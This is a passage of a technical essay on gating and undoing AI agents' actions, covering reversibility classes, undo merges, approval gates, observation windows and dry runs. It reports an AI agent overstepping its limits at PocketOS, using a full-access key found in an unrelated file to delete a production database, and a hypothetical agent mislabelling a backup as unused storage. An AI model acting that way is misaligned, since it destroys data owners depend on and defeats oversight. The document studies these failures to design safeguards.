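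Even reading can have an irreversible effect. When an agent fetches a web page, the address it requests can carry a customer's password to whoever owns the site. Waghmare and Sufi therefore raise any call that could send data out to R4 once the agent has read something, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs of one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rule would have stopped all 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action, while adding nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. A rule that covered only writes would have stopped 18 of those attacks, because stopping the other 11 requires counting a page fetch as a possible leak.

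### An undo that erases a colleague's work

An undo that restores the old state perfectly can still destroy data. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files. They had a program make an edit for the agent and a second writer change the file afterwards, then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit.

Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the second writer's work every time. Adding a check that blocks the restore if anyone has since changed the file preserved the later work but left the mistake in place. A three-way merge compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, and removes only the agent's change. It succeeded in all four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs. In the four cases where both edits were on the same line, it changed nothing and left the decision to a person.

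The same thing happened in Git and SQLite, where 16 scenarios were run on six tools. In Git, a common way to undo a commit is to step back by one. If a colleague has added a commit since the agent's, this removes the colleague's commit from the history and keeps the agent's, though the colleague's file stays on disk. In SQLite, deleting the table the agent created also deletes the row a colleague has since added to it. The database then looks exactly as it did before the agent acted, so an automatic check against the starting state would pass.

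Some undos were incomplete even when nobody else was involved. The documented undo for a Git commit worked in ordinary cases, but if the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, it restored the files without restoring Git's markers that a merge was under way. Deleting a new SQLite table with automatic numbering left behind a harmless, empty internal table. An ordinary update was final as soon as the call returned, so the database's rollback command could not reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi chose these tests to probe weak points, so the results don't show how often undos fail in general. They also made the edits one after another, and edits made by two programs at once would be harder to undo.

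These results expose a gap in a neater way of defining the classes. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible by their algebra. An idempotent action, in their sense, leaves the world unchanged, as reading a file does. An action *a* is reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that

*a*⁻¹ ∘ *a* = identity

In words, doing *a* and then its inverse leaves everything as it was. Creating a file and then deleting it is one of their examples. (It works in only one direction, since creating an empty file does not undo the deletion of a full one.) The definition is exact, but it assumes that nothing happens between the action and the undo. If a colleague does *b* in between, a good undo has to leave the colleague's work standing:

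*a*⁻¹ ∘ *b* ∘ *a* = *b*

Restoring the whole file fails this test because it removes *b* along with *a*. The three-way merge passes when the edits don't overlap. If they overlap, there may be no result that a program can safely choose.

The algebra is more helpful for working out what happens when a user revises the instructions halfway through a task. Zhai and colleagues show that a reversible step only needs to be undone, a compensable step that conflicts with the new instructions causes some unavoidable loss, and an irreversible one makes it impossible to satisfy them fully. The proof follows directly from the definitions. In practice, a better tool could have prevented these problems, but a better model can't reduce them once the agent has acted.

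They also propose rolling back only to the point just before the earliest conflicting step that can't be exactly undone. In tests with simulated tools, this discarded 0.78 finished steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting over. Quality was about the same (3.07 and 3.17 out of 5).

### Searching for a way back before acting

A registry mostly rates tools one at a time. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a gate that searches for a sequence of undo steps before it lets a change through. An expert first writes down how each tool's effects relate to the other tools, with a confidence *w* between 0 and 1. The kind of relation sets the score:

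| Relation | Airline example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool undoes the effect exactly | None | *w* |
| The same tool can undo it while some condition holds | Changing the bags on a reservation | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another action makes up for most of it | Changing flights and paying the price difference | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses up something irreplaceable | Using a single-use certificate | 0 |
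| The action has an effect outside the system | Emailing a certificate | 0 |

The score of a whole sequence is the score of its weakest step,

score = min(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ)

and POLAR vetoes anything below 0.80.

Suppose an airline's agent plans to change the bags on a reservation, move the passenger to another flight and email a certificate. The bag change scores 0.99, the usual value for that relation in the tests. Compensable steps scored 0.855 or 0.81 depending on the loss, and this example uses 0.81 for the flight change. POLAR works backwards from the latest step, since the agent would have to undo that one first. The bag and flight changes together score min(0.99, 0.81) = 0.81 and just pass. The email scores 0, so adding it lowers the score to min(0.99, 0.81, 0) = 0. POLAR then refuses the sequence and reports the email as the reason.

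Taking the minimum score means one dangerous step counts even when the other nine are safe, but it ignores losses that add up. Ten flight changes at 0.81 each score 0.81 together, even though somebody pays ten price differences. POLAR adds up losses only to choose between ways to undo the actions, so an operator would still need a cap on total losses. The threshold matters too, since at 0.90 POLAR would have refused about a third of the 979 plans it approved in one set of runs.

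Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, using six models as the agent and 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and business. POLAR raised the average task reward in only 8 of the 18 combinations. It helped the weaker models most on the airline tasks, where it raised Qwen3-8B's reward from 0.351 to 0.462. The two strongest models did worse with it in five of their six combinations, and gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the shop tasks. Current agents are much stronger than any of the six, so if the trend continues, a gate that vetoes on this basis would mostly hinder them.

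Task reward measures how well the agent completes the task, not harm, so this result doesn't show that POLAR fails to prevent harm. A veto that stops a legitimate refund lowers the reward, and the benchmark has no separate score for damage avoided. Nobody labelled which of the 1,745 calls POLAR blocked would have been harmful. In the shop, it mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, many of which customers had presumably asked for.

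The gains are just as hard to interpret. In one variant, Kang and colleagues let POLAR use only exact inverses. The airline's tools have none, so the gate refused nearly every change, yet the reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Weak agents may simply do better when something stops them from making changes. POLAR has one clear advantage over blanket refusal: it identifies the step that can't be undone, so a person can check whether the expert's entry is right. But it never runs the undo steps it finds, and the Git tests showed that a documented undo often needs an extra condition.

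### Holding effects back until the task is done

Another approach is to delay the changes until someone or something has checked them together. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, extend the database transaction to an agent's whole task:

1. Changes to files go into a shadow copy. The agent sees them, but nobody else does.
2. Emails, posts and requests to outside services wait in an outbox.
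3. Cordon records which earlier results each change or message depends on, and checks everything as one unit.
4. If the check passes, Cordon applies the changes to the real files and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards the changes and cancels the messages.

Checking a whole task can catch problems that checking each call separately would miss. An agent investigating an outage might read a log that contains a secret key, summarise the log and post the summary in a company chat. Each step is routine, but together they may leak the key. In 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues built both the workflows and the stand-ins, so the gap is probably smaller in practice.

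The shadow copy also makes undoing simpler. In 15 trials with failed tasks, Cordon left no differences, and the agent's work could resume each time. Git's restore and reset commands left a median of 73 differences because they ignore files that Git isn't tracking, and work could not resume in any trial. With an added clean-up command, work could resume in 12 of the 15 trials. The remaining failures involved file permissions, which Git mostly doesn't record.

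A transaction can hold back only the actions that pass through it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Cordon's guarantees don't cover plugins with hidden effects or services it can't observe. Once Cordon releases an email, its effects can be compensated for but not undone. Holding an action back also causes problems when the next step depends on its result. If an agent needs a flight's confirmation number to book an airport transfer, it can't get one while the flight booking sits in an outbox. The operator then has to release the booking early or split the task in two. Tasks also take longer. In Cordon's tests, with every request approved, the mean task took 31 seconds instead of 26, including the wait for approval.

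### The PocketOS deletion

All of these methods depend on someone's belief about what a recovery mechanism covers. When an agent at PocketOS deleted the company's production database in April 2026, several such beliefs proved wrong at once.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, reports that it was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. It found the key it needed in an unrelated file. The key gave full access to the account, and the volume had the same name in staging and production. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in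 Writing* that the production database and all its volume-level backups were gone.

Volumes deleted through Railway's website stayed recoverable for 48 hours, so anyone who knew the website could have expected to be able to undo a deletion. The agent sent its request to the API, Railway's interface for other programs, which deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab confirms this on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The same deletion therefore belonged in R1 or R4 depending on whether the request came through the website or the API. Eleven days earlier, the customer antjanlaban had run into the same difference after deleting the wrong production volume through the API. In the customer's support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent.

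Railway warns in *Postgres backups restores* that its volume backups "protect against data mistakes, not against deleting the volume itself". Wiping a volume also deletes its backups, so Railway recommends exporting the data separately. A backup can therefore make one action reversible but not another. If the agent had overwritten a few thousand reservations, the volume's backups would probably have been enough to restore them. Some other backups do cover deletion. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes copies that the company stores independently of the volume, so customers can restore them after the volume is gone.

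*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Railway first indicated it couldn't recover any of PocketOS's data, then restored it, apparently in full. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters whether or not a customer sets up backups, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable.

In hindsight, the action was R3, because the data was recoverable but only with an outside company's help. Before the call, nobody at PocketOS had good reason to count on that, and the employee's reply eleven days earlier would have put the action in R4. A gate has to rate an action by the recovery it can confirm in advance, so R3 would have been the wrong rating at the time, even though the data was later recovered. The recovery also didn't undo everything, because PocketOS's customers had spent more than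 a day without their reservation records.

A registry of named tools might have missed the call, because the agent typed a raw web request on the command line instead of using a tool called "delete volume". A gate that checked only the tool's name could not have distinguished the request from any other command. The rule that unrecognised calls are R4 would have stopped the call, provided the gate applied the rule to the command's text as well as the tool's name.

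### Making an action easier to undo

Railway changed the tool within days. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that deletions through the API are now soft for 48 hours, like those on the website. In a soft deletion, the system hides the data and erases it only later. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. A mistaken deletion can be undone within those 48 hours, and the next section covers whether anyone notices it in time.

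Soft deletion protects data only if every operation that can destroy the data goes through it, and wiping a volume apparently didn't. In *Production Data Loss*, a support thread about a database lost on 7 May, a reply to muckenhammer-create (2026) distinguishes deleting a volume, which has the 48-hour grace period, from wiping it. The agent's credentials must also not allow it to empty the recycle bin, which an agent trying to free up disk space might well do next. Soft-deleted data takes up storage, and it remains even when somebody has a good reason to want it gone, such as a customer who has asked for erasure. The service also still goes down as soon as the data disappears from it. PocketOS would have had an outage anyway, though a much shorter one if someone had quickly found how to undo the deletion.

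Drafts are useful for actions whose effects can't be undone. An agent can prepare an email, a web page or a set of configuration changes without anyone outside seeing them, so a mistake in a draft does almost no harm. Abdelwahab describes how Railway collects changes to a project and shows the user the differences before any take effect. Sending or publishing is then the only irreversible step, and gating can focus on it, provided the agent can't take that step alone.

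Most of the remaining actions can be undone if the prior state is saved first. The copy should be kept in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach, because the call that destroys the original may otherwise destroy the copy too. Restoring alongside the damaged data is also safer than overwriting it. Railway's *Point in time recovery* describes a restore that creates a second database while the first keeps running, so people can copy out only the rows they need and keep whatever colleagues have added since. Railway's *Backups* explains that when a customer restores an ordinary volume backup, the company keeps the previous volume in the project, detached from the service, so the restore can itself be undone if someone picked the wrong backup.

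Waghmare and Sufi's file tests also suggest recording who changed what after the agent acts. Without that record, nobody can tell whether an undo is safe or would erase a colleague's later work. Neither a recycle bin nor a backup helps once an outsider has read a message, so the main protection for anything that leaves the company is to keep it as a draft first.

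## Estimating when harm would show, and setting observation windows

Railway's 48-hour grace period allows a deleted volume to be recovered only if somebody notices the deletion in time. That is likely for a production database, because the website stops working, but unlikely for an archive that an accountant opens once a year. A gate therefore has to estimate the detection delay before it can determine how long an action should wait or how much to rely on being able to undo it.

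Operators wait between the stages of a rollout (the observation window) and before an action becomes final (the holding period). For example, when a customer deletes an encryption key with AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion*, the key stops working at once, but AWS destroys it only after a holding period. This lasts 30 days unless the customer chooses another length between 7 and 30. An administrator can narrow that range, so an agent's credentials could allow only the full 30 days. AWS suggests setting an alarm for any attempt to use the key during the wait, so that the customer can cancel the deletion if a program still needs the key.

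This holding period works well because the harm starts on the first day, while it is still reversible. Many others delay the harm until the period ends. An email held in an outbox for an hour gives nobody a reason to complain, so the hour is useful only if someone reads the email before it is sent.

Even 30 days can be too short for a key that a company uses once a year. According to AWS, the deletion page shows when each key was last used, which helps if somebody looks at the date and asks what the key was for. Some keys come in pairs, with a public half that outsiders use to encrypt messages, and AWS's *Create an alarm that detects use of a KMS key pending deletion* warns that the alarm can't detect use of the public half. A business partner could keep encrypting messages throughout the wait, and nobody would be able to read them once the key is deleted.

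### Estimating the delay

Past incidents are the best place to start. For each one, an engineer notes when the change took effect and when its harm first became observable, which is often well before anyone diagnosed it. The share of incidents visible within a wait of length *W*, written *F*(*W*), is then the forecast for new faults. If 14 of 20 earlier faults were visible within 12 hours, *F*(12 hours) is 70%. Brooker also wants the wait to be based on data about how long teams take to detect and react to real faults.

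Damage to stored data can take a long time to show. Google's *Data Integrity* reports on 19 efforts to recover lost data. The hardest cases involved slow corruption or deletion that people discovered weeks or months after the bug went live. Google also finds that users or engineers detect most data problems and account hijackings within 60 days, so it sees little reason to keep deleted data for longer. However, a good number of cases may still be undetected after 60 days.

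Records like these make harm seem to appear sooner than it does. For a change made three weeks ago, they can only include harm that appeared within three weeks, and they omit any harm that nobody has found. They also usually contain few faults. Even if all 20 past faults showed within 12 hours, the true share that take longer could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

Where there is no record, the cycle that triggers the effect gives an estimate of the delay. A wrong tax rate does no visible harm until the next billing run. If an agent removes a server's old address, programs that cache the address for 24 hours will keep working until their copy expires. If an agent deletes a script that only the year-end accounts need, nobody may notice until January. When several programs depend on the thing the agent changes, the observation window has to cover the longest of their cycles, because those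 with shorter cycles can keep working even when one with a longer cycle is going to fail.

If harm shows only when a recurring process runs, the start of the wait matters more than its length. For example, when invoices go out on the 1st of each month, a 12-hour wait that begins on the 2nd is certain to miss a billing fault, but one that begins on the evening before the run will probably catch it. Rescheduling the change doesn't lengthen the wait, whereas a wait long enough to cover any start date would last a month.

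The estimate must also include the time until a person or a program checks for harm. Gmail runs programs that check stored mail for inconsistencies, and most run daily, so its engineers expect to find a data-corrupting bug within 24 hours. The largest check is too big to run in one day, so Google splits it into 10 to 14 parts and runs one part a day. A fault in any given part can therefore go unnoticed for up to two weeks. If a billing run is nine days away and a check of the invoices runs daily, the delay is up to ten days. More frequent checks shorten the delay but use more computing resources, and Gmail's checks take up a significant portion of its total.

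A longer observation window won't reveal harm if the monitor measures the wrong thing. On 30 September 2026, Microsoft was updating gateways that connect customers' own networks to its cloud. Each gateway has a redundant twin, which was supposed to be updated only after the first gateway was healthy again. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), restarted gateways were marked healthy before they had recovered their routing information, so the update moved on to their twins and some customers lost both gateways. The affected gateways fell back on older saved settings after about 30 minutes. Microsoft expects to have a stricter health check by March 2027.

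Users often notice problems that automated monitoring misses. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Detectr, a Google system that uses a language model to group complaints from social media, support tickets and forums into reports of possible outages. Engineers learned of many outages mainly through Detectr. But a complaint helps reveal harm from an agent's action only if someone can connect the two, which gets harder as the weeks pass.

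### How long Amazon waits

AWS (2021) gives the typical waits in an article by its engineer Clare Liguori that first appeared in 2020. Amazon calls them bake times.

| Stage | Minimum wait afterwards |
|---|---|
| One machine, or a small share of requests, at the start of each wave | 1 hour |
| The first region | 12 hours |
| Each later group of regions | 2 to 4 hours |

With further waits inside each group, a change takes four or five business days to reach every region. The first region has few customers, to limit any harm, and the second is busy, so customers there are likely to use all of the new code. The early waits are the longest because engineers know least about the change then.

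Clock time alone is an especially poor measure in a region with few customers, which has many quiet nights, so Amazon also requires a minimum amount of work, for example at least 100 requests to the particular function that creates a resource. How much such a count proves depends on how rare the fault is. If a fault breaks a share *q* of requests, the chance of at least one failure in *n* requests is

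1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

provided the requests are independent of one another.

| Requests that the fault breaks | Chance that 100 requests include a failure | Requests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | over 99.9% | about 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | about 30,000 |

A hundred requests are enough to reveal a common fault but will usually miss a rare one. That figure is only AWS's example, and a busy service gets far more requests in 12 hours. A single failure also has to stand out from ordinary errors, and the requests have to exercise what the agent changed. If an agent changes the refund rule, the gate should count refunds, because even 3,000 address lookups wouldn't test the change.

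Amazon allows shorter waits for urgent changes, such as security fixes, but the team's most experienced engineers must review the change and its urgency. The change still goes through every stage, and people watch it throughout. An agent shouldn't be able to shorten its own wait by declaring an emergency, because an agent that has misread the situation may well believe there is one.

### What a wait is worth

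The benefit of a wait can be put in money. Suppose an agent wants to change a pricing rule for all customers, and the gate applies it to a few of them first. The expected loss is

*p* × [*F*(*W*) × *f* × *L* + (1 − *F*(*W*)) × *L*]

where

- *p* is the chance that the change is harmful
- *L* is the loss if a harmful change reaches everyone
- *f* is the share of customers exposed during the wait
- *W* is the length of the wait
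- *F*(*W*) is the chance that the harm of a bad change shows within that time.

If the harm shows in time, the company loses only *f* × *L*. If it doesn't, the rollout continues and the company loses *L*.

Take *p* = 2%, *L* = $1,000,000, *f* = 1% and *W* = 12 hours. Without any staging, the expected loss is 2% of a million, or $20,000. To get *F*(*W*), assume that the delay follows an exponential distribution, which means that harm that hasn't shown yet is equally likely to show in any coming hour. With a mean delay of *m*,

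*F*(*W*) = 1 − *e*^(−*W*/*m*)

If the mean delay is 6 hours, *F*(*W*) is 86.47%, and the expected loss is

0.02 × (0.8647 × $10,000 + 0.1353 × $1,000,000) ≈ $2,880

If the mean delay is 30 days, *F*(*W*) is only 1.65%, and the expected loss is

0.02 × (0.0165 × $10,000 + 0.9835 × $1,000,000) ≈ $19,670

The same wait removes about 86% of the loss in one case and less than 2% in the other. Reducing the loss in the slow case to $2,880 would require a 60-day wait.

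Waiting also has a cost, which the formula leaves out. Suppose each hour of delay costs the company $50 in lost benefit. With a mean delay of 6 hours, the first hour of waiting saves about $3,040 and the 25th still saves $56, so a wait of about 25 hours is best. With a mean of 30 days, the first hour saves only $27, and every later hour saves less. On those figures the company shouldn't wait at all, because a wait that it could afford would almost never reveal anything. (A later section takes up such actions.)

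The result depends heavily on *F*, the quantity operators know least about. An operator who considers the two mean delays equally likely should expect to lose about $11,280, almost four times as much as in the quick case, so uncertainty about the delay is a reason to plan for a slow one. The exponential curve also fits poorly when harm follows a calendar, as when *F* stays at zero until a billing run and then jumps. The formula assumes that *L* is the same whenever the harm appears, although slow harm usually has longer to grow, and that the harm to the few exposed customers can be repaired.

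### When the undo runs out first

The detection delay also limits how long an action stays reversible. Somebody has to notice the harm, work out the cause and carry out the repair before the means of repair disappears, so

undo window > detection delay + response time

A 30-day backup can't undo harm found on day 45, and it may not undo harm found on day 28 if diagnosis and repair take three days. The gate can account for this by giving a reversibility class an expiry date. An action that is R1 because of a 30-day backup becomes R4 when the backup is deleted, unless there is another way to recover the data.

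The advertised figure also overstates the window. The newest backup may already be a full interval old when the agent acts, so the guaranteed window is the retention period minus the interval between backups. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, which guarantees windows of 5, 20 and 59 days. Forty-five days after a mistake, a customer with all three schedules would still have a monthly backup from before it, but that backup could lack up to 30 days of changes made before the mistake.

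Data loss at Google Music, Google's former music service, came to light a month after the program that caused it first ran. On 6 February 2012, Google first ran a new version of the program that erased tracks users had deleted. The first stage removed the references to the audio files. Nothing seemed wrong, so Google let the second stage remove the audio itself. On 6 March, a user reported that some tracks were being skipped. Two days later, engineers found that the program had wrongly removed about 600,000 references, which affected 21,000 users.

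Google requested the backup tapes on day 31. If it had kept backups for only 30 days, the last good copies would have expired between the complaint and the request. The tapes held 436,223 of the deleted tracks, and restoring them took more than 5,000 tapes and almost a week. The program had deleted another 161,000 tracks before they were backed up. Most of those were copies from Google's store, which it could replace, and it asked users' devices to upload the rest again. Google has since added alerts for runaway deletion. It recommends monitoring total deletions across all users, with an alarm at, say, ten times the normal high, because one user's deletions vary too much to be a useful signal.

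How quickly people respond depends on when the agent acts. AWS's automatic deployments don't start at night, at weekends or on holidays, and many of its teams also avoid Fridays and late afternoons, because a fault may take hours to surface and people respond more slowly out of hours. An agent works at any hour, and if it deletes something late on a Friday, a 48-hour grace period ends before anyone is back at work.

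### Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025

Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that receives web traffic for its customers at more than 200 sites around the world. When a customer changes a setting, Microsoft sends the new configuration to all the sites in stages, and each stage must pass a health check before the next one starts. On 29 October 2025 a bad configuration passed every stage and took the service down worldwide. Pingoru's *Global issue with Azure FrontDoor CDN* (2025), a record of the outage at an affected company, reproduces Microsoft's review in full.

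| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:35 | Valid changes by a customer, made across two versions of Microsoft's software, produce faulty configuration data |
| 15:36 | Pre-production servers load the data and report that they are healthy |
| 15:39 | The data has reached most sites |
| 15:41 | Servers start to crash, first in pre-production |
| 15:43 | The protection system blocks all further changes |
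| 15:45 | The crashes have spread to all sites |
| 00:05 | The service is back to normal |

The wait between stages was about one minute, but the crash came about five minutes after a server loaded the data. According to *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025), the bug was in a background task that cleared the old configuration from memory, which ran only after the server had loaded the new one and reported success. Each health check also rechecked the previous stage, a sensible precaution, but most sites had the data two minutes before the first server crashed.

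The detection delay was therefore very short, but the one-minute observation window was even shorter. Waiting six or seven minutes in pre-production would probably have stopped the change before it reached any customers. Microsoft's engineers chose one minute because customers across the industry expect their changes to take effect worldwide within 5 to 10 minutes, and all the stages had to fit into that time, not because faults appeared that quickly. Microsoft takes two to three weeks to roll out new versions of its own software and allows more than 12 hours for shared security data.

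Automatic rollback could no longer undo the change either. The system saves a configuration as the "last known good" version after a successful rollout, and it had saved the faulty one before the crashes began. Microsoft decided against going back to an older version, to keep the system stable, and engineers removed the bad entries by hand. Reloading the servers then took about 4.5 hours. The outage lasted more than eight hours, although the protection system had reacted two minutes after the first crash.

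Microsoft lengthened the waits and added stages, so a change took about 45 minutes to reach every site. It also shortened the delay before a fault shows. Servers now finish all the work on a new configuration before they report success, so a fault of this kind shows within 10 seconds at each stage. Each server also has a separate process, the Food Taster, that loads every new configuration first and handles no customer traffic. When engineers gave it a deliberately faulty configuration in January 2026, the Food Taster crashed and the update stopped within about 5 seconds, according to Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Azure Front Door*. By March, Microsoft had cut the time to reach every site from about 45 minutes to about 20. Shortening the delay usually helps more than lengthening the waits, because every later change then needs a shorter wait.

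### Claude Code, March and April 2026

A crash is at least unmistakable. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got worse in a way that was hard to tell from bad luck. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces several weeks of complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning so that the model would answer faster. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Users preferred the old setting, and Anthropic restored it on 7 April.
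- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning again at every later turn, so the model became forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the quality of the code. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

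Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks, and none of the evaluations it ran showed a drop. When engineers later ran a broader set, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. More weeks with the first set would presumably have found nothing, because none of its tests could detect the fault. *F*(*W*) can therefore level off far below 100%, however large *W* becomes.

A small drop in quality also takes many trials to detect. Suppose a change lowers the share of tasks an agent completes from 70% to 67%. A tester needs about 3,750 separate tasks with each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that drop from random variation. A hundred tasks would be enough to detect a crash, but with a drop this small, the results would mostly reflect random variation.

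Clock time partly explains why the memory bug was missed. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a 40-minute test could not trigger it. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch it. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, one of them by hiding it in most command-line sessions. Even with users' reports, the engineers took over a week to find the cause.

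Anthropic now promises gradual rollouts, broader evaluations and soak periods (observation windows) for any change that might make the model less capable. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact public version. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) argues that showing a change to 5% of users for six hours reveals nothing when the problem surfaces only in complaints three weeks later. That is true of a six-hour stage, but a stage of several days would probably have done better at catching the memory bug, because people leave sessions idle over lunch every day and the complaints would have come mostly from users who had the change.

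### What an agent may do while it waits

An agent usually has more work to do during an action's observation window, and some of that work can defeat the purpose of waiting. Suppose an agent changes a price on Monday, with a three-day window, and on Tuesday sends 2,000 invoices at the new price. The price is still easy to change back, but customers already have the invoices. At Google Music, the first stage of a deletion wrongly removed references to audio files, and because that stage had seemed to go well, the second stage deleted the files themselves.

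A reasonable rule is that the agent takes no irreversible step until every action that step depends on has passed its observation window. In the meantime, the agent can read, prepare drafts and work on unrelated parts of the task. For example, it can write the invoices on Tuesday and send them on Thursday. It should leave the old data and the backups alone, since they are needed to undo the earlier actions.

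The agent should also avoid making other changes to the system it is watching. If it makes five changes in an afternoon and errors rise in the evening, somebody has to work out which change caused them before undoing it. Anthropic's three changes affected different groups of users at different times, and together they looked like a vague, general decline. Front Door applies a strict version of this rule to each customer's changes. According to Microsoft's *Front Door FAQ*, a change may take up to 20 minutes and any further ones queue until it has finished, so back-to-back changes can take about 40 minutes. Google's agent for repairing live systems also waits a set time after each repair to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again only if it doesn't.

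Waits add up when each step depends on the one before. Ten such steps, with a 12-hour wait after each, take five days. An agent could make all ten changes together and wait once, but then a fault could be in any of them. AWS has the same problem when changes pile up outside its deployment hours, because a bigger batch is more likely to contain a bad change.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect ordinary soak times to become bottlenecks as AI writes more of the code, with companies aiming for up to four times as many changes. The growth is already visible elsewhere. Coding agents trigger more than half of the deployments at the hosting company Vercel, up from under 3% six months earlier, according to figures from June 2026 that paddo cites. (They include previews that no customer sees.)

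An observation window doesn't by itself limit how many changes a company can make. At Amazon, a new change can enter the first deployment stage as soon as the previous one has moved to the second, so a team can release several times a day even though each change takes most of a week to arrive everywhere. But if a change turns out to be bad, dozens of later ones may already have gone out on top of it, and going back to the last good version would also remove their bug fixes and security patches. Google's answer is to put new behaviour behind switches, so that engineers can turn off one faulty part and leave the rest, and to have AI write a targeted repair quickly.

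Google also wants rollouts to adapt their speed to the evidence, using automatic checks sensitive enough to judge a system's health much faster than a fixed soak time allows. It describes this as an area for investment and reports no results yet. Microsoft's experience suggests that the approach can work for faults that appear as soon as the software acts, since Front Door's changes sped up again once its checks became faster. If an action's harm depends on a monthly billing run, the observation window still has to include that run, because a more sensitive check can't make it happen sooner.

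## Rehearsing an action before it runs

An observation window usually starts after an action has taken effect, so monitoring detects harm only after somebody has suffered it. A rehearsal is a way to look for harm before the action runs. The simplest kind is a dry run, in which a program computes and shows what an action would do without doing it. Google requires dry-run support in the tools it gives to agents. Other rehearsals involve checking a configuration mathematically, running the action on a copy of the system, or having a language model predict the result.

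### Computing a list of changes

Many companies describe their servers, networks and databases in text files and let a program make the real infrastructure match. Terraform, made by the company HashiCorp, is a widely used program of this kind. It keeps a state file, which records the real objects it manages. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains how Terraform works out what a change would do:

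1. It reads the current condition of the objects in the state file.
2. It compares them with the description in the text files.
3. It lists the changes that would make the two match.

The list ends with a count. In an example from HashiCorp, this is "4 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy".

Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, offers a more realistic dry run. The real server checks permissions, fills in default values, applies the company's own policy checks and returns the resulting object without storing it. If a policy check has side effects, Kubernetes fails the dry run to avoid them. A few values, such as generated names and network addresses, will probably differ in the real run.

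A Kubernetes dry run needs the same permission as the real request, so an agent that can rehearse a deletion can also carry it out. It is safer for the gate to hold that permission and rehearse the deletion for the agent.

Dry runs are good at revealing misspelt names, forbidden settings and unexpected deletions. They don't start anything, so they can't show that a new program will crash on its first request. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) describes a system that writes infrastructure files with a language model, checks their format and syntax, and then runs a trial deployment, because files that pass both checks can still fail when the cloud provider tries to build from them.

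### An agent deletes unused storage

Suppose someone asks an agent to save money by deleting storage volumes that nobody has read for 90 days. The agent finds four, removes them from the Terraform files and reports that it will "remove 4 unused volumes". Terraform then lists the changes it would make, and the gate looks up when programs last used each volume.

| Planned change | Last read | Last written |
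|---|---|---|
| Destroy build-cache-a | 140 days ago | 141 days ago |
| Destroy build-cache-b | 133 days ago | 133 days ago |
| Destroy load-test-results | 201 days ago | 203 days ago |
| Destroy orders-backup | Never | Last night |

The count is 0 to add, 0 to change and 4 to destroy, as the requester expected. But the plan should not run, because it would destroy orders-backup. That volume meets the agent's definition of unused because nobody reads a backup until something goes wrong, but a program still writes to it every night.

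Two simple rules would catch this. The gate could stop any plan that destroys a backup, an encryption key or a database, and any plan that destroys something a program has written to in the past 90 days. The second rule would work even if the volume had an uninformative name such as vol-7. Both rules have to use the computed list, because the agent's summary repeats its mistake. The gate should also hold back the whole plan instead of dropping one line, because the agent chose the other three volumes by the same faulty test.

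### Approving one exact plan

By default, Terraform's apply command computes a new plan and asks for approval of it. If a person reviews a plan at 10:00 and an automated job runs apply at 14:00, the job may make changes the person never saw. To prevent this, Terraform can save a plan to a file and later carry out exactly that plan.

A reply in the support thread *Question on "Error* explains how Terraform detects that a saved plan is out of date. Each state file has a lineage, which identifies the series of state files it belongs to, and a serial number, which increases whenever Terraform saves a changed state. The saved plan contains both values, and Terraform applies the plan only if they match those in the latest state file.

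This protects against another Terraform run in the meantime but not against changes people make outside Terraform. If a colleague puts signed contracts on build-cache-a at noon, the state file stays the same, and at 14:00 the approved plan deletes the contracts. The gate therefore also has to save the facts behind the approval, such as the last-written dates, and check them again just before the plan runs. A few seconds still pass between that check and the deletion. Kubernetes can close this gap for updates, because each object has a version number and the server rejects an update that includes an old one.

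Strict matching can reject plans unnecessarily. kansberry had two automated jobs that shared a configuration, and the second job's plan failed as stale even though the first job had changed nothing. If dozens of agents work on the same files, an approval could expire before anyone uses it. Saved plans also need secure storage, because they contain any passwords in the configuration as plain text.

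### The DataTalks.Club deletion

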